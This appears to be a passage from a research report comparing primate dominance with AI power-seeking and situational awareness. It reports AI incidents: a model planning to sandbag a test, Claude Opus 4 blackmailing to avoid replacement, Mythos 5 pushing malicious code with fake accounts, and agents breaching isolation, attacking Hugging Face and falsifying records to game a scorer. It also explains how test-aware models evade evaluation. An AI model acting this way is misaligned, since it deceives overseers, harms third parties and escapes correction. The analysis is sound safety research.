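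*SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports that o1, an older OpenAI model, also did worse when it could negotiate. The models in that study mostly proposed deals that benefited both sides, and they often kept communicating in the same simple way after a betrayal. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes language models as surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination.

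A model that plays passively by default may still be able to play aggressively. Mistral-Small, another small model, initially used 58.9% of its orders to keep units where they were. When the researchers rewrote its instructions to insist on attack, this fell to 24.1%. With the new instructions, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. The instructions included some tactical advice, so greater aggression may not account for the whole improvement. But nobody retrained the models, so a model's default behavior is a poor guide to how well it could pursue power.

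In a further experiment, every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the researchers told the model playing Turkey which method to use to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. This result is better evidence about the listeners, all copies of Mistral-Small, than about the persuaders, which lied because the researchers had told them to.

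Companies train chat models to say what they are, so o1 could almost certainly have told an opponent more about itself than Cicero could. Yet o1 did worse when it had to negotiate. AI systems therefore seem able to have either political skill or self-knowledge without much of the other, but Cicero and o1 differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

### Asking a model about itself

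Early chat models knew a few facts about themselves but had trouble using them. In her talk *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra (2023) said that a model of the time "doesn't quite know how to point to itself". She observed that it could write working code but could not reliably write code that called the model itself.

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues turned such observations into a test, the Situational Awareness Dataset. Some questions ask whether the model can affect something in the physical world, whether it wrote a certain passage, or whether a text comes from a test or from a conversation with a real user. Others give an instruction that a model can follow only if it knows which model it is. Every model they tested did better than chance, but even the best fell well short of the human baseline on some tasks. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated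 Strategic Behaviour* (2025), Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues still found scores on such benchmarks unimpressive, though they expected them to rise.

They also describe an early case of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had read that it would not be deployed if it did too well on a biology test, and it planned to give some wrong answers. It then suspected that the real test was whether it would cheat in this way, and answered correctly. But it wrote all of this in its reasoning, apparently without realising that the testers would read it.

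Kovařík and colleagues use some simple arithmetic to show why evaluation awareness matters. Suppose the chance that a coding assistant is misaligned is 50%, and that a misaligned one would write insecure code at random in 1% of tasks. It would then pass 1,000 tests in a row with a probability of

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

so after a clean record the odds that the assistant is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognises every test, and behaves well in all of them, is certain to pass. The tests then reveal nothing, and the chance that it is misaligned is still 50%. Awareness doesn't have to be perfect to do most of this damage. If the assistant recognises 99 tests in 100 and misbehaves in 1% of the rest, it passes all 1,000 about 90% of the time, and a clean record lowers the chance that it is misaligned only from 50% to 47.5%.

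More recent models show a good deal of evaluation awareness, although the amount measured depends on the method. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models simulated cybersecurity challenges that were really tests of whether the models would stay within their instructions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified this kind of test 45% of the time. Anthropic's later models suspected such a test much more often, both while working and when asked.

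The gap between 2% and 45% could mean that Mythos 5 was able to work out what the exercise was for but seldom thought about it, or that being asked made it suspicious. Animal researchers have to rely on behavior, while we can also question a model. But its answer shows what it can conclude when asked, and that conclusion may have played no part in its earlier behavior.

Introspection is closer to what this report calls reflective self-knowledge, and testing it requires checking a model's answers against what is happening inside it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this by inserting the pattern of activity for a concept into a model while it was working and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models sometimes said yes and named the right concept, but they usually failed.

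Detecting an inserted concept is better evidence of introspection than fluent talk about inner states, because the researchers knew what they had inserted. Robert Hampton used a similar method with rhesus monkeys when he controlled whether there was anything to remember and then let the monkey decline the test. But a model that can sometimes detect an inserted concept may still be unable to tell why it chose one plan over another. A model can also be very good at recognising tests and poor at introspection, because it can do so from clues in the text it receives.

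### When a model has something to lose

In the best-known experiments that combine power with self-knowledge, a model learns that someone plans to replace it and that it has information it could use against that person. Kovařík and colleagues recount Anthropic's report that in one such scenario Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time, threatening to reveal an extramarital affair. The model had leverage, in the primatologists' sense, and used it. Like the system in the Model C example, it also had to connect the planned replacement with itself, although the scenario made this easy.

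Later in 2025, Anthropic's larger study "Agentic Misalignment" put models from several companies in similar situations. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much more often when it wrote that the scenario was real than when it wrote that the scenario was a test. If the model's belief caused the difference, tests that models recognise will make them look safer than they are. But the researchers did not control what the model believed in each run, and a run already heading towards blackmail might have been less likely to include doubts about the scenario. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to change the evidence the model has about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes.

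A test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) went wrong in July 2026. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately made the test conditions permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that this caused no real-world harm. This incident was the most severe case, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

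The fake accounts suggest a simple kind of power modeling. Mythos 5 had identified the person whose approval it needed and tried to influence that person by inventing supporters, whereas a chimpanzee has to recruit real allies.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had known they were not. Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

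With about four of these edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which may have behaved well partly because it more often suspected a test. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did also depended on the question's wording. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

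These models could state a fact about their situation but did not act on it, whereas a monkey acts on information about its position that it cannot state. Ngo and colleagues' definition of situational awareness requires a system to use such knowledge in choosing its actions. By that definition, Mythos 5 had less situational awareness during the task than its answers suggested, so a questionnaire would have overestimated it.

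One possible explanation is that the question of real harm didn't come up during the runs. Depending on the model, 43% to 89% of the runs that ended in an attack contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to carry on. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers found clearly invalid arguments only for the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable models from the same company.

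The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of a motive than it looks. The maintainer was real, so bad arguments would tend to support the wrong answer whether or not the model had a motive. The comparison with less capable models is more persuasive, because it makes incompetence an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive, if there was one, was to finish the task. If so, influence over the maintainer was an instrumental goal for Mythos 5, unrelated to rank or survival.

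The simulated challenges covered 100 scenarios. The table shows how often each of the eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and how often its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
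| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so a low figure in the middle column does not always mean that a model held back on principle. These models might attack more often if attacking were easier.

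Anthropic's newer models mostly gave better reasons, for example that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from this suspicion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or awareness of being tested.

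GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that its surroundings were fake, and it attacked in about a third of runs. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may decide that an attack hurts nobody, but one that thinks somebody is testing its conduct has a reason to behave. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it would be in real use.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

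Situational awareness played a larger part in an incident at OpenAI the same month. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

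A few agents organised the others by handing out hundreds of assignments, and one of these coordinators wrote in its reasoning, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." Other agents looked for those with little left to lose and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but teach the other agents something. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, believes that the group reached milestones that no agent of similar ability would have reached alone. This is hard to reconcile with the survey's description of language models as poor at coordination, which is based largely on games and probably on weaker models.

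These agents knew they were in a test, that something would score them, and that many others were in the same position. Without that knowledge, they would have had no reason to look for the scorer. But they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they went to great lengths to get around this check. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have passed with answers they already had.

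The agents also had gaps in their self-knowledge. The agent that started the main channel of communication apparently thought the others had discovered it independently, and did not fully realise its own part in bringing them together. Many agents tried to falsify the record of what they had done, but they seemed uninterested in altering the record of their reasoning, which plainly showed their intentions. A group of agents can therefore pursue access and influence effectively with an incomplete and partly false understanding of its own situation. This case does not show whether a group could do so with no such understanding, because the agents' motive came from their beliefs about being scored.

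### What a cleaner test would look like

Current frontier models often have both social skill and self-knowledge. They can work out whose approval they need, organise allies and recognise tests, though not reliably. When such a model seeks influence, we can't tell from the result whether its self-knowledge was necessary, helpful or irrelevant. Cicero lacked self-knowledge but acted only within the game of Diplomacy, so neither it nor the frontier models are a close counterpart of the baboon.

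A clean test would need two models that differ in self-knowledge and as little else as possible. Researchers could remove everything about AI systems and how companies train and test them from one model's training text, and remove the same amount of unrelated material from the other's. They would then have to confirm that the first model lacked situational awareness, both by asking it and by watching how it behaved, and that the two models were equally good at ordinary planning.

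Both models would then manage part of a simulated company with rivals, possible allies and a budget. Nobody would tell them to seek power, but having more would help with the work. Some opportunities would depend only on facts about others, such as who controls the budget and who has fallen out with whom. Other opportunities would depend on a fact about the model itself, as with a notice that engineers will retrain one of the five models in the building.

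If the model without situational awareness did as well as the other model on the first kind of opportunity but missed the second kind, that would be good evidence that a system needs such awareness only where its own fate is involved. If it did worse on both kinds, self-knowledge would seem to help with power more generally. If it took both kinds, the researchers would have to test its self-knowledge again, because it might have worked out its situation from what it came across in the company.

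Researchers should also change one fact at a time, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, and compare the model's behavior with its answers when asked. Training two models from scratch on filtered text would be expensive at the size of the leading models, and models that are too small might fail at politics regardless of their self-knowledge. But Duffy and colleagues found that a much smaller model, with 24 billion parameters, can already play a full game of Diplomacy, so researchers could start with models of that size.

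## Where does the comparison between primates and trained AI fail?

Baboons and trained AI systems differ in much more than self-knowledge. Some differences weaken the inference from primates to AI, because political skill without reflection may depend on things that baboons have and AI systems lack. Others only limit which AI systems the inference covers. Researchers have argued most about the difference in motive.

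### Is dominance an evolved drive?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the Facebook AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our primate ancestors because intelligence helped them rise in rank and reproduce. But intelligence, like horns or flight, is a means and doesn't supply goals. Natural selection gave our ancestors their goals, and AI systems never went through it. Zador and LeCun point out that male elephants fight for dominance, while female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear rank order. Intelligence can hardly explain the difference, and they suspect testosterone does.

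If they are right, we can learn little from how chimpanzees pursue rank about whether an AI system will want power. That alone would not weaken the inference from primates, which concerns what a power-seeker has to know. But a drive may also reduce how much an animal has to know. A young male chimpanzee that enjoys winning and hates giving way will compete for rank without understanding what rank is good for, because natural selection favored ancestors that competed for it. An AI system without such a drive would have to work out for itself that power would help with its task. That takes strategic awareness, though not necessarily any reflection on its own mind. So the difference in motive weakens the inference for systems that would seek power only as a means. It matters less for a system in which training has produced something like a drive, for instance because taking control was rewarded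 so often that it became a habit.

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell replied to Zador and LeCun with the example of a robot that protects itself only in order to fetch the coffee. LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and he compared building it without safeguards to building a car without brakes. He argued that if the safeguards failed, a second machine designed only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Zador compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but unnatural.

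Russell thought companies build machines with the wrong objective all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook used to choose what to show people by maximising clicks. Russell took this as proof, because a capable company had given a bad objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found it unremarkable because the company had noticed the problem and changed the objective. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suspected that they differed partly over how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting objectives right, but Russell would not.

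LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. Otherwise, he argued, solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other. He is right that an instrumental goal lapses when it stops being useful, whereas an animal that craves rank may go on craving it. But an instrumental goal can be very strong while it is useful, as when people work for money for forty years without a hardwired drive for it.

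Alexander Turner, who was then trying to prove that most goals favour seeking power, later criticised both sides. He objected that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, that doesn't mean nothing else can. He thought Zador and LeCun were right to ask why the objectives people choose for AI would reward seeking power at all. In his view, nobody in the debate realised that they were arguing about a probability. This is the probability that seeking power is the best policy, or that the system will learn to do it, given a certain environment and our beliefs about the objectives the system might have. Russell's example of the robot shows only that this probability is above zero, while LeCun's example of orangutans could show only that it is below one.

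### Do orangutans lack the drive?

Orangutans are a worse example than LeCun supposed. Some adult males, called flanged males, have large cheek pads and a throat sac and can weigh twice as much as the others. *Conflict resolution in socially housed Sumatran orangutans (Pongo abelii)* (Kopp and Liebal, 2018) reports that two flanged males rarely meet, but that their encounters are always hostile and often end in injury or even death. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* reports that at Gunung Palung in Indonesian Borneo, 81% of the males that researchers had followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans. Zador and LeCun concede in their own article that competing males sometimes fight.

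Wild male orangutans seem to have little to gain from rank. In 3,434 hours of watching flanged males at Gunung Palung, observers saw only six interactions between two of them, according to *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* (Scott, Banes and colleagues, 2024). Females live far apart, so a male cannot keep rivals away from several at once. Four males fathered the five infants whose paternity the researchers could establish for the main study years. One of these fathers ranked below a male that had no known offspring in that period.

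*Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* (van Noordwijk, LaBarge and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that dominance poorly predicted which males became fathers at Tuanan, also in Borneo. The fathers tended to be older and to spend more time in the area.

High rank seems to bring a male more offspring where females gather. In Scott and colleagues' comparison of their results with those from other sites, the most successful male fathered about 57% of the offspring in a typical period at the two Bornean sites with feeding stations, compared with a third at the two sites where all the orangutans were wild. Feeding stations may bring so many females together that one male can monopolise them. However, the samples are tiny, and one of the sites with feeding stations had data on only one flanged male. On Sumatra, where orangutans are more sociable, a dominant flanged male can keep a fertile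 female almost to himself for weeks, according to *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*. His control is incomplete even there, since unflanged males fathered six of ten infants at one Sumatran site.

Male orangutans therefore do compete for dominance, and they benefit from it most where it gives them control over something. We can't tell from this whether instrumental goals are weak, because natural selection may have given these males a drive for dominance that suits a scattered population, or they may have a strong drive and seldom meet a rival. An AI system that works alone on short tasks may be in a similar position to a wild orangutan. If many systems had to compete for a fixed amount of computing power, they would be more like the males at a feeding station.

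### Wild animals and domestic ones

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems are subject to natural selection, contrary to what Zador and LeCun assumed. AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: they vary, later systems inherit features from earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Natural selection usually produces selfish animals, so Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AI.

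Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became gentle and obedient. The result depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. AI development also differs from natural selection because companies copy one another's ideas and redesign whole systems at once. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality. But they would expect the drives that worry Hendrycks mainly if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time.

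How soon this could happen is disputed. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that current trends may soon produce AI systems able to evolve. They too distinguish cases in which people control reproduction from cases in which selection arises in an open environment. Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the second kind is further away than they suggest. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to put off preventing serious harm. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that this principle ignores what people lose by doing without a technology, though he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI.

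If AI systems are domesticated, wild primates are a poor guide to what they will want. Chimpanzees inherited whatever helped their ancestors against rivals, while AI developers keep whatever satisfies customers and passes tests. But breeders remove only the traits they notice and object to. The domestic hens whose pecking order Schjelderup-Ebbe recorded still competed for rank after thousands of years of selection by people. Domestication therefore makes primates less useful for predicting motives, but it does not affect the conclusion that an animal can compete for power without reflecting, since hens show this as well as baboons do.

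### How much power would an AI system want?

AI systems have no evolved drive for power, so the case for expecting them to seek it relies largely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, including power, are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad argues that nobody has established the strongest version of this claim, in which many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently ending human control.

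One common defence of the argument that AI will seek power is that developers will fail to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend. Thorstad grants this, but points out that a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea also has the wrong goals and threatens nobody. The argument works only if systems would accept the end of human control to get what they want. The known failures are much smaller, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad adds that language models understand instructions far better than such simple agents do. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused for the right reasons.

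GPT-4o's refusal is weak evidence because a model's answers don't reliably predict its actions. Mythos 5 could write that an attack would harm a real person and still carry it out in a simulation. But pressing one programmer to accept malicious code is far less extreme than taking control of humanity, so Thorstad's point about degree still holds.

The other defence is mathematical, and its best-known version is Turner's theorem, which holds that few goals favour shutdown because it leaves a system with only one possible outcome. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of many harmless states that the system can never leave, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland has five states and staying on offers three outcomes, a random ranking of all eight has a five in eight chance of putting a Dreamland state first. By the same reasoning, most systems would choose to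 enter Dreamland. We might object that any sensible system would regard the Dreamland states as much the same, but then we can infer little from the number of states about what a system will prefer, in Dreamland or elsewhere.

He also objects to treating goals as random. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of assigning that person's values across the four options would favour a crime, yet most people are in no danger of committing one, because their upbringing didn't give them values at random. AI training is imperfect, but it doesn't assign values at random either.

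The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which answers an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. Roughly, Tarsney counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. He makes this precise in several ways and proves that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, and more likely on the stricter definitions. But many positions cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, which makes the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, which leaves each of the others with a chance of one in six. The table gives the average value two different agents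 get if each makes the best use of its position.

| Agent | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The first agent prefers A and the second prefers B, so we cannot predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals. We can predict it if one option is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no agent of this kind can do better. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about AI systems with a good chance of getting such power. It may predict little about systems in a world of many powerful rivals, where pursuing power is risky and rules out other good things.

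Even an alpha chimpanzee or baboon depends on his allies. Primates therefore provide evidence about ordinary competition, while the worst fears about AI concern power that doesn't depend on allies, which no primate has had the chance to gain. This greatly narrows the comparison but doesn't weaken it for ordinary competition.

Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, so Thorstad's objection about upbringing still stands. Thorstad seems right that there is no good argument for the strong claim, but the claim could still be true. A system could also do serious harm while seeking much less power than the strong claim describes.

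### Learning with and without second chances

Primates get a lot of practice. A baboon meets the same rivals every day for years, and if it misjudges one, it usually suffers a chase or a bite and can try again. The simple mechanisms that might explain its skill, such as a readiness to fight or a running score for each rival, all depend on this feedback.

Where contests are rare, as among orangutans, males may rely on something much cruder than a record of who beats whom. In 15 years at Tuanan, observers saw only 132 hostile encounters in which they could identify both males. Van Noordwijk and colleagues report that on Borneo, the long gaps between meetings and changes in the males' physical condition seem to rule out a stable rank order. A flanged male instead announces himself with a long call that carries for more than a kilometre. When he hears another male's call, he may answer, approach,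 keep quiet or move away. The researchers treat his calling as a sign of how confident he feels at that moment.

An AI system that wanted to prevent its own retraining might get very little practice. If each attempt carried a 10% risk that engineers would notice and retrain it, only about one system in eight would make 20 attempts without being retrained. Such a system would have to rely on foresight, and on knowing that it was the one the engineers planned to retrain. This weakens the inference from primates, because the system would get little of the feedback that lets an animal succeed with so little understanding.

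The comparison fails only where mistakes are final. An AI agent that bargains with the same suppliers every day gets as much feedback as a baboon, and could learn whom to press and whom to placate without representing much about itself. Developers may also give a system millions of practice rounds in simulation. Animals can learn a good deal from other animals' contests, as the pinyon jays did, and language models are trained on accounts of many quarrels between people.

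### Opponents who can change what one wants

A dominant chimpanzee can beat a subordinate or chase it away from food, but he can't inspect its brain, change what it wants or replace it with a more obedient version. AI developers can do the equivalent of all three to their systems, though they do the first two imperfectly. LeCun expects this to make AI systems much easier to control than people, whose goals society can influence only from outside, through education and law.

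Bengio agreed that people have more control over machines, but thought that a sufficiently intelligent system might foil attempts to set its objectives. LeCun proposed using an equally powerful AI to set them, much as some training methods use one network to evaluate another's output. Bengio replied that such evaluators tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed evaluator goes wrong.

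Boudry recounts an argument by Müller and colleagues that developers will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. Boudry accepts that this is probably true, but notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. The comparison is flawed because no dog could find out what the breeder was selecting for. An AI system that sought power would have to get past its overseers, and it is hard to see how it could do so for long without understanding what they look for.

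Suppose developers build 100 systems, 10 of which have goals the developers would want to remove. Five of those 10 recognise tests and behave well in them. The other five misbehave, and the developers discard them. Testing has reduced the share of systems with unwanted goals from 10% to about 5%, but the five such systems that remain can all recognise tests. The developers have therefore unintentionally selected for situational awareness among systems with unwanted goals.

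Boudry and Friederich consider a similar objection, that an AI system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that this is close to circular, because the system must already be selfish to want to hide it. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, who has to explain where the selfishness comes from, but it is less reassuring in general. A system needs only some goal that its developers would remove to have a reason to hide it, and imperfect training could produce such a goal without natural selection. Boudry and Friederich say that their argument does not rule out catastrophes that arise this way.

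Boudry also suggests, in an essay for Human Progress, that developers could set a system's reward to zero whenever it resists shutdown. This rule would deter only resistance that people notice, so it too would give an advantage to systems that can detect when people are watching.

Primates and AI systems differ in whom they need to understand, and this difference probably weakens the inference from primates more than any other. A baboon needs to understand only other baboons, which cannot change what it wants. An AI system dealing with its own developers needs to know what they can see, what they would object to and what they could do to it, including changing what it wants. That knowledge makes up most of situational awareness.

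However, a system can gain influence with almost no situational awareness as long as its overseers are happy with the results. Facebook's click-maximising system had enormous influence over what people read, though it could hardly have known what it was or who was checking it. Russell feared that systems of this type would learn to manipulate people to meet their targets. Facebook's system had no need to hide anything, because for years it did what the company wanted. Similarly, the weakest male in a trio of chimpanzees does well because neither rival sees him as a threat.

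### Learning about power from books

A baboon learns about power from other baboons, and their quarrels teach it nothing about how its own mind works. A language model learns about both subjects from the same enormous collection of text, which describes how people win allies and deceive rivals, and also explains how companies train language models, how researchers test them and why people might switch them off. Animals may have political skill without self-knowledge because self-knowledge would be hard to evolve and bring little benefit. A language model gets much of the general part of self-knowledge, the part that applies to language models as a class, from the same training that teaches it everything else.

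A model does not learn which model it is from text alone, but companies usually teach it this in later training. This is a small addition once the rest is in place, and test results suggest that current models have largely learned it.

The primate inference is still valid despite this difference, but it is less useful for language models, because one skilled enough to outmanoeuvre people will seldom lack the knowledge that the primates managed without. The inference applies better to systems that learn from narrower data, such as a program that trades shares or allocates electricity.

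The training text also complicates the dispute over motive. Boudry argues that when Claude attempted blackmail in Anthropic's experiment, it was continuing the story it was given. The scenario was full of hints at blackmail, and the model's training text described many scheming people. Boudry quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who compares this to a model producing romantic text when placed in a romance novel. On this view the model had no goal of its own, but Boudry still considers the behaviour a good reason not to give such a system free access to one's email and bank account.

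If the explanation is right, power-seeking has a source that neither side discussed in 2019. Zador and LeCun are right that AI systems did not evolve in competition with rivals, but the people who wrote their training text did. A model could therefore reproduce the behaviour of an ambitious primate without having the drive behind it or calculating that power would be useful.

Imitation should depend heavily on how a situation is presented, so researchers could test for it by removing the dramatic details and seeing whether the behaviour stops. The UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 came closer to this by accident, because it was a technical exercise with no threat to replace the model. Mythos 5 still invented supporters to pressure a stranger. That fits Russell's account, in which influence is a means of finishing a task, better than a story about a machine fighting for its life.

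### Many copies

An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas a chimpanzee has one body and loses everything if that body dies. Boudry takes this difference as a reason to doubt that AI systems will want to preserve themselves. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that one AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop, with no lasting entity among them. It is unclear what such a model would be protecting.

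Copying can remove a program's reason to resist being switched off. Suppose two copies of a program are working separately on a job worth 100 points, and either can finish it. Each has an independent 10% chance of being switched off first, so the job fails only 1% of the time. A copy that gives up 2 points to make itself impossible to switch off would gain at most 1 point in return. Now suppose the 10% risk is instead that the company withdraws the model and switches off both copies together. The job then fails 10% of the time, so protecting one copy gains 10 points for the same 2. To tell these cases apart, the program has to know that it has a copy and whether the same decision would stop both. No animal needs this kind of knowledge about its situation.

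Copies might also make unusually reliable allies. Chimpanzee coalitions are unstable because each partner wants the benefits for himself, and Caplow assumes in his reasoning about trios that each member wants to control the others. Copies that all wanted the same result in the world would not care which of them was in charge, but they would be rivals if each cared only about its own score. Their reliability as allies therefore depends heavily on what training has taught them to want. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents urged others to ruin their own tasks for the benefit of the group, which chimpanzees would be unlikely to ask of each other.

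A large number of copies can make up for a lack of skill. If each copy has one chance in a thousand of stumbling on a password it should not have, the chance that at least one of 1,200 copies finds it is about 70%. None would need to know much about people or about itself. If a copy that finds it can tell the others, they also get some of the practice that a single system facing its developers would lack. However, each failure gives the developers another chance to notice.

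Copying a system adds facts about its own situation that may be worth knowing, but it also lets systems that know very little gain access by trying many times. Evidence from primates doesn't help us judge which effect is larger, because every coalition observed among them consisted of a few individuals who knew each other and had separate interests. The inference from primates is therefore safest for a single system dealing with a few rivals, and weakest for thousands of copies acting together.
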